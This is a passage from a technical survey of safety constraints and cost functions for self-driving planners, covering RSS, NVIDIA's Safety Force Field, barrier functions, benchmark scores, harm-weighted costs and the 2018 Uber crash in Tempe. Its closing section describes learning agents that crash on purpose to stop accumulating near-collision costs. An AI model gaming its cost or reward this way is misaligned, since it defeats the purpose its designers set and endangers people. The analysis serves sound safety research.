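The safety proof works by induction. If a car starts at a safe distance and responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe, it gets back to a safe distance or stops without hitting the vehicle ahead. On a road with many vehicles, each one sets a cap on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest. The caps never conflict because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the lengthwise part with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

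With these values, RSS counts the 20 m state in the running example as dangerous, but a car that follows the rules never gets there by itself because it would have responded at 35.6 m. It can still end up there if another driver cuts in and stops, a case the proof doesn't cover. When the other driver fails to respond properly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a duty to swerve or brake harder if that would avoid the crash without breaking the car's obligations to anyone else.

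RSS and a near-collision cost can take effect at the same gap. The cost then penalises the car for as long as it stays in the near-collision state, even if another road user put it there, whereas RSS restricts only what the car does next.

### Objections to RSS

Most objections concern the values of the parameters. If B, the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead, is too low, that car can brake harder than assumed and cause a crash that the proof rules out. If B is infinite, the following car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

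*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that good values are hard to choose because road and vehicle conditions vary so much. In the last row of the table, allowing for a follower on snow and a leader on a dry patch more than doubles the gap, and other drivers will constantly cut in front of a car that keeps 46 m in city traffic. *VLM-CASE* (2026) draws on studies that fitted RSS to recorded driving and similarly concludes that values matching average drivers can be too loose for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. The car could adjust the values to the conditions, but the proof would then depend on it recognising snow in time.

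The formula can also give too short a distance when the follower can brake harder than the leader. It compares only the two stopping points, which is enough if the follower has the weaker brakes. Suppose a car at 20 m/s follows a lorry at 15 m/s, and both brake with no delay, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car stops in 25 m and the lorry in 28.1 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car is faster for the first 1.25 s and gets 3.1 m closer to the lorry in that time. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* identifies this omission and extends the model to cover it. A designer could instead assume that every leader brakes at least as hard as the car, which would require a 10.9 m gap in this example.

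According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), RSS can also assign responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and someone benefits. An example would be a driver who brakes harder than the limit B to avoid hitting a child. This matters for courts and insurers, but much less for a planner choosing its next action.

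### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes NVIDIA's alternative. Every road user has a *safety procedure*. For a car, this means braking at least as hard as a set schedule requires while settling into its lane or current course. The car's *claimed set* is the space and time it could occupy with any braking from that schedule up to the hardest possible. As long as no two road users' claimed sets overlap, everyone can still stop safely.

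A *safety potential* measures how much the sets overlap. It is zero when they are separate and positive when they intersect. One suggested version uses the time between the first predicted contact and the moment the vehicles would have stopped. The next action must improve the potential at least as much as the safety procedure would.

Suppose the schedule requires braking at 6 m/s², and a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle 16 m ahead. Braking at that rate, the car would hit the stopped vehicle at 5.7 m/s and need another 0.96 s to stop, so the potential is 0.96 s. The table shows the potential 0.1 s later.

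| Action | Potential | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1.19 s | No |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 0.96 s | Yes |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 0.87 s | Yes |

Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 14.1 m and avoid the collision. The condition also allows braking at 6 m/s², which would not avoid it. So the constraint alone does not ensure the best response once the car is in danger, and another part of the planner has to favor the harder braking.

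The change in the potential is the sum of one part due to the car and one due to the other road user. The safety procedure never makes either part positive, so if both road users do at least as well as the procedure, the potential cannot rise from zero and they cannot collide.

The method handles steering and braking together, so it allows some manoeuvres that are forbidden by rules that treat lengthwise and sideways distance separately. In a traffic jam, a car may have to edge diagonally into a lane before it has a safe gap from the vehicle behind in either direction. A rule that requires at least one of those gaps would leave the car stuck. Nistér and colleagues also keep right of way out of the calculation, so the car must brake for a cyclist even if the cyclist should have given way.

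### Barrier functions and safety indices

RSS and the Safety Force Field were designed for traffic. Control engineers use a more general tool, the *control barrier function*, which is a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. At every moment the action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The safety margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The designer picks α, and a larger value lets the car brake later.

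For the running example, let h be the gap minus the car's stopping distance when braking at 6 m/s², and let α be 1 per second. At speed v, the car must brake at 6 × (1 − h/v) m/s² or harder.

| Gap at 15 m/s | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.3 m | None |
| 30 m | 11.3 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 6.3 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.3 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |

A barrier function restricts the car gradually, whereas RSS goes from requiring no braking to requiring at least 6 m/s² once the response time is over. In this respect a barrier function resembles a smoothly rising cost, but no amount of reward can justify violating it.

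A *safety index* φ has the opposite sign, so it is positive in unsafe states. *SRMPC* gives the condition on the next state as

φ(next) < max{φ(now) − η, 0},

where η is a small positive number. From a safe state, the car must stay safe. From an unsafe state, the index must fall by more than η at each step until the car is safe again.

The index in *SRMPC* combines distance with closing speed. In its simplest form, with a 5 m minimum distance, it is

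φ = 5 − gap + k × closing speed.

Whether the car can meet the condition depends on the constant k. With k = 3 s, the index reaches zero at a gap of 50 m for a car closing at 15 m/s, and the car needs just over 5 m/s² of braking to lower the index. With k = 1.5 s, the index doesn't reach zero until the gap is 27.5 m, and the car would need more than 10 m/s². It cannot brake that hard, so it violates the condition, even though full braking would stop it 13 m short of the obstacle.

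A designer therefore has to show that every state classified as safe under the rule has at least one permitted action. *SRMPC* assumes suitable parameters and does not prove this. The reachability methods described earlier can prove it for a small model, because their value function accounts for the best action available to the car.

### Learning the goals and constraining the plan

A year before RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a way to combine learning with hard constraints. Rare accidents make a learner's scores very noisy, so their method lets the learner choose only what the car should try to do.

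The learned part outputs a set of "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle that specifies whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner turns these into a cost. For example, if the label is "give way", the cost is zero when the car reaches the crossing point at least 0.5 s after the other vehicle. If the car would arrive only 0.2 s after, the cost is the 0.3 s shortfall times a weight.

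The planner, which is not learned, then finds the lowest-cost trajectory that meets the hard constraints. These require the car to stay on the road and not come close to the predicted position of any other vehicle at about the same time. A badly trained policy can make the car hesitate or choose the wrong gap, but it cannot make the planner produce a plan that breaks these rules. Giving way is still handled as a cost, so the planner may give up some of that half-second to go faster.

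They demonstrated this on a double merge, where vehicles enter from both sides and many have to cross to the other side. They started from human driving and refined the policy through ten rounds of self-play. They call the result a demonstration because it relied on private software and data. They report no collision rates.

Each plan in that demonstration covered only one second. A minimum-distance constraint applied over so short a plan brakes the car too late, as the short-sighted planner described at the start does. RSS avoids this problem because its safe distance includes the whole stopping distance, however short the plan.

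### Turning constraints into costs, and costs into constraints

*SRMPC*, posted in December 2025 but dating from a 2023 conference, uses the safety-index condition as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The cost of an action is

c = max{φ(next) − max{φ(now) − η, 0}, −0.1}.

When the action breaks the condition, the cost is positive and equals the size of the breach. When the action satisfies the condition, the cost can be negative, but not below −0.1. This limit keeps the learner from becoming extremely cautious to accumulate negative cost.

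The conversion loses the main property of a constraint, which is that under the original condition no later behaviour can make up for a violation. With k = 3 s, η = 0.1 and time steps of 0.1 s, a car that holds 15 m/s at 20 m from a stopped vehicle raises the index by 1.5 in one step, and the cost is 1.6. Without discounting, sixteen later steps with a cost of −0.1 each would cancel it.

The policy trained on this cost suggests a trajectory, and a conventional planner then improves it under softened collision constraints. The researchers tested each part alone and both together on a simulated three-lane motorway. The table shows the share of 1,000 drives that ended in a collision or off the road.

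| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with collision constraints | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned policy with the safety-index cost | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Both combined | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The planner with explicit collision constraints did worst. Its constraints had slack, so the planned path could violate them. The solver also replaced them with linear approximations that are accurate only near the previous plan, so it could get stuck with a poor plan when a better one lay on the other side of a vehicle. Even the combined method failed in more than a fifth of drives, which is far too often to treat the index as a safety guarantee.

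A *run-time filter* uses a cost to block individual actions after training. Tomashevskiy starts with a total cost budget for the drive and divides what remains by the number of steps left to set a threshold for the next action. In dense or rapidly changing traffic, the filter lowers this threshold further. If the policy proposes an action whose cost exceeds the threshold, the filter substitutes the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk.

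For example, with a budget of 2 for 40 steps, the first threshold is 0.05. If the car uses half the budget in the first ten steps, the threshold falls to 0.033. If it incurs no cost for thirty steps, the threshold rises to 0.2 for the last ten, so the filter allows four times as much danger as it did at the start. This is consistent with a budget, but it may be unacceptable because it allows more danger to pedestrians near the end of the route.

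Across four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% without retraining the policy. The same policy drove with and without the filter, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons of safety methods. The next table shows the results for merging onto a motorway, with columns ordered from the least to the most change in traffic.

| | Steady | Mild change | Average change | High change |
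|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 10.0% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 2.5% |
| With filter | 0.05% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

In the most changeable traffic, the filter made hardly any difference. The unfiltered policy crashed least there, which is strange because that setting should be the hardest, and its results varied between runs by far more than the difference between the filtered and unfiltered results. In most tests, the filtered car's minimum distance to other vehicles was shorter than the unfiltered car's, even though the filter is supposed to keep the car from getting too close. Tomashevskiy interprets this as a sign that the filter intervenes selectively, but it also suggests that distance alone explains little of the improvement.

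RSS can also serve as a filter. In the arrangement that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on, the ordinary driving software controls the car while the RSS distance is safe. When the distance is unsafe, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The ordinary software regains control only once the distance is safe by a clear margin. Engineers then have to prove only the simple controller and the switch correct, not the learned policy.

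### What each guarantee takes for granted

All these guarantees are conditional, and they differ in what they promise as well as in what they assume.

| Method | About sensing and the car | About other road users | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Positions and speeds are right, and the car can brake at b | They brake no harder than B and respond properly | No collisions; if others break the rules, the car at least does not cause one |
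| Safety Force Field | True values lie within the stated error ranges | They do at least as well as their safety procedures | The same |
| Barrier function or safety index | The state and the model of the car are right | They move as the model allows | The car stays in the safe set if a permitted action always exists |
| Learned goals with a constrained planner | Positions and speeds are right | They follow their predicted paths | No close approach within the plan |
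| Tomashevskiy's filter | The cost estimate is right, and an acceptable fallback exists | The estimate reflects what they will do | Each action's cost stays under its threshold |

The last row gives the weakest guarantee. An action with a cost below the threshold can still lead to a crash if the cost doesn't account for speed or the other driver does something unexpected.

RSS and the Safety Force Field require only limits on what other road users might do, not a detailed forecast of what they will do. This is an advantage over a planner that relies on one predicted path. But the limits have to hold for the worst driver on the road, and the full no-collision result requires everyone to comply. Someone who runs a red light or falls asleep at the wheel breaks that assumption.

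Sensing errors can cause every method in the table to fail. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot guarantee it will avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if it fails to detect that vehicle. Nistér and colleagues use the worst-case values within each error range. For missed objects, they propose running the calculation on three or more separate perception systems and allowing only actions that the majority permit. This works if the systems fail independently, but dense fog or an unusual vehicle might cause several to fail at once.

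Hard constraints and costs both have to account for road users the car can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. The Safety Force Field assumes that hidden road users may be present wherever someone could reasonably be, moving at up to a reasonable speed. It also assumes that a pedestrian who isn't paying attention could run in any direction. These assumptions make the car slow down near blind corners, but the designer has to judge what is reasonable, just as when setting a threshold for a cost.

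### Scores that multiply for crashes and subtract for near-collisions

nuPlan and NAVSIM, two widely used benchmarks for driving software that use recorded drives, treat collisions differently from near-collisions within a single score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that when the planner is at fault for a collision, nuPlan multiplies the score for the whole scenario by 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or more than one object, and by 0.5 for hitting a single object such as a cone. The score is also zero if the vehicle leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress.

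In nuPlan, a low time to collision (TTC) only lowers a weighted average. A copy of nuPlan's settings at the University of Waterloo gives TTC and progress a weight of 5 each, and keeping to the speed limit a weight of 4. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) also lists a weight of 5 for TTC.

NAVSIM's original score, as *PlanWAM* (2026) sets it out, is

collision × drivable area × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)/12.

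Version 2 adds two multipliers, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists the weights in the version 2 average as 5 for time to collision (TTC), 5 for progress, and 2 each for lane keeping and two measures of comfort, with the weighted sum divided by 16. In both versions, the TTC term is scored as full points or zero. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents the version 2 score for an open-source driving system.

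| Plan, otherwise perfect | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| TTC too low | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| No progress at all | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| At-fault collision with one fixed object | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At-fault collision with a vehicle | 0 | 0 |

A planner that fails the TTC check therefore loses 5 weighted points, the same as for not moving. If it can raise its TTC above the threshold by giving up half its progress, it should do so, because it then loses only 2.5 points. This penalty is a fairly strong near-collision cost, although it doesn't depend on how far below the threshold the TTC fell.

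In the original version, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *MORE* (2026) notes this limitation. It also notes that the TTC check assumes constant speed and heading, so close following at equal speed passes. Version 2 adds a second stage with synthetic views of what the car might face next. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the score for the opening scene is multiplied by an average over these follow-up scenes, with more weight on those closest to where the plan ended. A plan that ends in a bad position can therefore lose points for the problems that follow, without a designer having to define a near-collision state.

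Version 2 also doesn't penalize a planner for failing a check if the human driver's recorded path failed the same check. This keeps planners from losing points for errors in the data or for situations that nobody could have handled better. But where the human driver let the TTC fall too low, the planner can do the same without losing points.

Even a multiplier that sets the score to zero after a crash is a hard constraint only within one scene. Benchmarks rank planners by their average score over many scenes, so the zero becomes a finite penalty that higher scores in other scenes can offset. A planner that scores 0.92 in 99% of scenes and crashes in the rest averages 0.911, which beats a planner that scores 0.90 in every scene without crashing.

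## Costs once a collision is unavoidable

At 10 m from the stopped vehicle, the car in the running example can no longer avoid a collision. It hits at 15 m/s if it holds its speed, but braking fully reduces the impact speed to 8.1 m/s and the kinetic energy to 29% of what it would have been.

If a cost function gives every unavoidable-collision state the same value, braking and coasting score the same, even though braking would lower the impact speed. Even a small penalty for harsh braking then makes coasting score better. A hard constraint against collisions can't be satisfied in these states, so the car follows whatever fallback its engineers programmed.

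### Slack variables and what they measure

A planner can use a slack variable s ≥ 0, as in *SRMPC*, to relax the constraint g ≤ 0 to g ≤ s. It then adds ρs or ρs² to the plan's cost to penalize the violation.

Suppose the constraint is that the impact speed must be zero, so that s is the impact speed. If the car brakes at a from the 10 m state, s² = 225 − 20a. With a penalty of a² for discomfort, the total cost is

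ρ(225 − 20a) + a²,

which is lowest at a = 10ρ. With ρ = 0.5 the car brakes at 5 m/s² and hits at 11.2 m/s. With ρ = 0.8 or more it brakes as hard as it can. At 20 m, where the car can still stop, a ρ of 0.8 makes it brake hard enough to do so.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this idea at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. The planner sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The rules in each tier share one slack variable at each 0.1 s step, and the weights on the squared slacks run from 10⁸ for safety down to 1 for efficiency. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints.

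In 150 recorded Waymo scenes, the planner relaxed its route rule on 17% of steps, the road-edge rule on 4.9%, the collision rule on 2.5% and the speed limit on 1.6%. Relaxing the collision rule means coming closer than a set distance, not necessarily hitting anything. The slack variables that allow this relaxation are supposed to guarantee that a plan exists, but the solver failed or missed its tolerance in 163 of 28,131 attempts. The car then braked gently, which is a poor default if the failures come in emergencies.

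A bigger problem for unavoidable collisions is that the slack here depends on how close the centres of the two vehicles are, not on speed. Suppose the set distance is 5 m, both vehicles are 5 m long, and the car cannot steer away. Over a three-second plan from the 10 m state, the squared slacks add up to about 2,200 if the car holds its speed and about 10,000 if it brakes fully, so holding speed gets the smaller penalty even though it causes the worse crash. This happens because the planner does not model the impact. In its prediction, the faster car passes through the obstacle and out the other side, while the braking car stops inside it.

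### Ranked rules

Another remedy is to decide in advance which rules the car should break first. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. A *rule* is a function that scores how badly a trajectory violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. For example, in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays 1 m into the next lane scores 1 m on the rule to stay in lane. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority.

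One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", so the planner always has a least bad option. If the designer ranks all the rules from first to last, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next only to break a tie. *Minimum-violation planning* uses this order to search for a trajectory.

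This works after a collision has become unavoidable only if the scores are graded. The table shows two rulebooks applied to the 10 m state. Each ranks a collision rule first, above a comfort rule against braking harder than 3 m/s².

| Plan | Yes/no collision score | Impact speed | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1 | 15 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 1 | 12.8 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 1 | 8.1 m/s | 5 |

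With the yes/no score, all three plans tie on the top rule, and the comfort rule then eliminates full braking. If the top rule scores impact speed instead, full braking wins on that rule alone. Censi and colleagues similarly recommend scoring harm to people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

Strict ranking has a drawback in ordinary driving. If minimizing collision probability is the top rule, cutting it from two in a million to one in a million justifies any delay. A designer can avoid this by giving some rules equal rank and adding their scores with weights. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted cost as the special case in which all the rules have equal rank.

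Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner also minimizes a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh a breach of safety. With their weights, only a very small breach can be outweighed this way. Being 20 m short of the desired headway adds as much to the cost function as a safety slack of 0.002 m².

Ranking helps less when two dangers belong to the same tier, as when a cyclist cuts in front of a car that has another vehicle close behind. Braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist but raises the risk of being hit from behind. *BAP-SRL* measured this kind of conflict in a standard constrained learner and found that the changes needed to satisfy different safety constraints often opposed and partly cancelled each other. Its method gives more weight during training to whichever constraint is under the most immediate threat.

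### Weighing probability by harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, grade collisions by expected injury. For each trajectory and each road user, they multiply the probability of a collision by the harm it would do to that person. They estimate harm as

H = 1/(1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where Δv is that road user's change of speed in the crash, c_area depends on where the impact lands, and the constants come from American crash records. H approximates the probability of a serious injury. People inside vehicles have one set of constants, and pedestrians and cyclists have another.

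The harm formula uses a separate Δv for each road user, which avoids the fault in the *BAP-SRL* cost described earlier. In the same example of a car hitting a cyclist at 15 m/s, the formula uses the cyclist's change of speed, 14 m/s, instead of the car's much smaller one.

The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many trajectories and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user.
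2. It sorts them into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for those in the highest level available. For valid trajectories, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, only risk counts.
4. It carries out the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then starts again.

In the 10 m state, every trajectory has a collision probability of 1, so the planner compares them by harm alone. For two cars of equal mass, Δv is 7.5 m/s if the car holds its speed and 4.0 m/s if it brakes fully. The planner brakes, and because comfort is left out of the calculation, no cost term favors holding speed.

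The risk cost combines the average risk across road users, the difference in risk between them, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also includes a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

Penalising differences in risk can lower the total cost when the planner makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose one person has a risk of 0 and another a risk of 0.2, and the cost is the average risk plus the difference, with equal weights. The cost is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the planner raises the first person's risk to 0.1 and leaves the second person's unchanged, the cost falls to 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25.

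Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the discount for responsibility. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the automated car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks for each group were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one for pedestrians and cyclists, and about the same for the car itself. In the accidents that occurred, total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners, but there were few accidents to compare.

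Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, 2026) object that this planner estimates every risk from the automated car's point of view. A driver with the car in a blind spot has less information about the car's path than the car has about the driver's. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that Geisslinger and colleagues ignore differences in severity. This seems wrong, since the planner's harm formula depends on both masses and treats pedestrians separately.

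Their own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the automated car's next move and minimises the average of the car's risk and everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenarios, it lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's risk. A planner that considered only the other road users had the worst total. The other vehicles never reacted to the car, and the researchers set each road user's uncertainty by hand, so the results show how the cost redistributes estimated risk but not whether it prevents injuries.

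Swerving or drifting can also avoid some collisions that braking alone cannot. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction and a car travelling at 30 to 72 km/h on a dry surface. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision (TTC), emergency braking alone avoided 45% of collisions, while a planner that could also swerve or drift avoided 81%.

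The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. These averages probably count an avoided collision as 0 km/h. If so, the remaining crashes were faster on average, at about 47 km/h compared with 34 km/h, presumably because swerving had prevented the milder ones.

Arab and colleagues also report that the car could lessen an unavoidable collision in only 1.9% of cases. This figure, which would make costs for unavoidable collisions nearly irrelevant at such junctions, must depend on a narrow definition of lessening. A car at 50 km/h with a TTC of 0.5 s can lose about 70% of its kinetic energy by braking on a dry road, even though it cannot stop in time.

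The scale of losses has seven levels, from a dissatisfied customer to a death. Braking alone reduced the loss by an average of 3.3 levels, and the evasive manoeuvres reduced it by an average of 4.7. Averaging the levels gives the step from injury to death the same weight as the step from annoyance to minor property damage, so this average would make a poor cost function.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

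On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and described in detail how Uber had designed the software to respond when it could not prevent a collision.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a *jerk* limit), to prevent a collision. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over during this time, but the software gave no alert when that second began. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to these limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.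 Uber had not designed it to brake up to these limits just to make a crash less severe.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each switch discarded her earlier movements |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software planned to steer round her |
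| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering round her was no longer possible, and the one-second suppression began |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Suppression ended, the alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, braked 0.7 s after the impact.

Uber's rules worked like a flat cost on unavoidable-collision states, since they gave hard braking no value once it could not prevent the crash. The limits also determined which collisions counted as unavoidable. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when suppression began. The next table gives the estimated impact speed for different responses from that moment, ignoring brake delay and the pedestrian's movement.

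| Response | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 17 m/s |
| Braking within both of Uber's limits | About 14 m/s |
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 10 m/s |
| Braking at 7 m/s² at once | About 8 m/s |
| Braking at 9 m/s² at once | Stops just short |

Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. The collision was therefore close to the limit of what braking could physically avoid, but the software treated it as far beyond that limit. The jerk limit mattered more than the braking limit, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need more than a second to reach 7 m/s².

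Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down often gave her time to get clear, which is another reason to brake even when the software has calculated that a crash is certain.

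Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads, as had switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. It also faulted the software's handling of pedestrians and Uber's poor oversight of its operators.

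After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake to reduce the severity of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### How much to charge, and when

Researchers seldom argue directly about what an unavoidable-collision state should cost, but their designs imply different answers. Thomas and colleagues' analysis of penalties supports charging the full cost of a collision on entry, because the crash is already certain and an earlier charge can be smaller. Planners that scale cost with harm give a reason to charge only part of that cost, since a crash at 3 m/s does less harm than one at 15 m/s. A designer might also charge only the step that removed the last way to avoid the collision, because nothing the car does later can undo it.

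Suppose the harm of a crash is proportional to its energy and equals 100 at 15 m/s. The table shows the total cost if the car is at fault for reaching the 10 m state.

| Charge | Brakes fully | Holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on entry, nothing later | 100 | 100 |
| 29 on entry, nothing later | 29 | 29 |
| 100 on entry, plus the harm at contact | 129 | 200 |
| Each step pays for the harm it makes unavoidable | 29 | 100 |

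The charge for entering a state where a collision is unavoidable can't be undone, so it affects only whether the car enters that state. Whether the car brakes afterwards depends only on how much braking would reduce the remaining cost. In the first two rows, braking doesn't reduce it at all, however large the charge is. Ending each training drive on entry creates the same problem, because the learner never practises what to do next.

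The last row uses the least harm m that the car can still achieve from a state, and charges each step

m(next state) − m(present state).

At the 14.1 m boundary m is 0, and at 10 m it is 29. If the car then brakes fully, m stays at 29 and there is no further charge. If it holds its speed, m rises to 100 by the time of contact. The charges add up to the harm done, and each action is charged for the part it caused. Gelo and colleagues' method, described at the start, assigns charges in a similar way, using a predicted probability of a violation.

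Applying the full cost as soon as a collision becomes unavoidable can also distort earlier choices. Suppose a car must choose between a certain bump at 3 m/s, with a harm of 4, and a swerve that has a 20% chance of a crash at 15 m/s, with an expected harm of 20. If the bump is assigned a cost of 100 because it is unavoidable, the car will swerve. The best argument for the full cost is that harm estimates are uncertain, since a car predicted to brake to 3 m/s may slide on ice. That uncertainty justifies estimating harm cautiously, but hardly means that every collision should be treated as equally bad.

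### When another driver creates the state

If another car cuts in and stops 10 m ahead, m jumps from 0 to 29 even though the automated car did nothing to cause it. Penalising the automated car for the jump adds noise to its training and may make a cost limit impossible to meet. Never penalising it for such jumps removes any incentive to drive defensively, for example by not staying beside a lorry that is about to change lanes.

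The cost function can instead charge the car for exposing itself to the risk. If pulling alongside the lorry carries a 1% chance of a cut-in that leaves a least harm of 29, the car is charged 0.29 for pulling alongside, whether or not the lorry moves. If the lorry does cut in, the car is charged nothing more for the 29 that is now unavoidable, but up to 71 more if it fails to brake. Over many drives, the average charge matches the average harm, provided the 1% is right. This fits the purpose of a safety cost better than a legal test of who could have prevented the collision, because a car that is not at fault can still reduce the harm.

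Censi and colleagues tested how considering blame changes which collision a car chooses. In a simulation with left-hand traffic, two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and moved towards it at 1 m/s. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 m/s², which made a collision unavoidable. When the rulebook scored all collisions by impact speed alone, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault over those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Staying in its lane protects the company from liability and spares a driver who has done nothing wrong, but the car crashes at a higher speed.

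Under Geisslinger and colleagues' discount for responsibility, the planner gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk faced by a road user who breaks a traffic rule. They argue that this discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. The NTSB found that the pedestrian in Tempe had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, so a planner with this discount could have given less weight to the risk she faced. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

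## How near-collision costs produce unwanted driving

A near-collision cost applies to thousands of ordinary manoeuvres for every crash it might prevent. If the cost is badly designed, the car can learn to wait forever at the end of a slip road, brake for harmless objects or crash on purpose.

### Crashing to stop the charges

Suppose each near-collision step has a cost of 1, while a collision has a cost of 20 and ends the *episode* (one training drive). A car that follows closely for 50 steps accumulates a cost of 50. If it immediately hits the vehicle ahead, its cost is only 20. Discounting at 0.975 per step reduces the cost of following to about 29, which is still higher than the cost of crashing.

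The cause is the value a learner gives to the time after the crash. Learners usually estimate a state's value by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the next state, which they set to zero when the episode ends. If continuing would bring mostly costs, ending the episode therefore looks better than continuing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*. Rewards that are always positive instead encourage the learner to put off finishing.

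Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured the effect on a simulated double pendulum by shifting the reward by a constant to make it always positive or always negative. One standard type of learner scored an average of 5,501 with the positive reward and 36 with the negative one.

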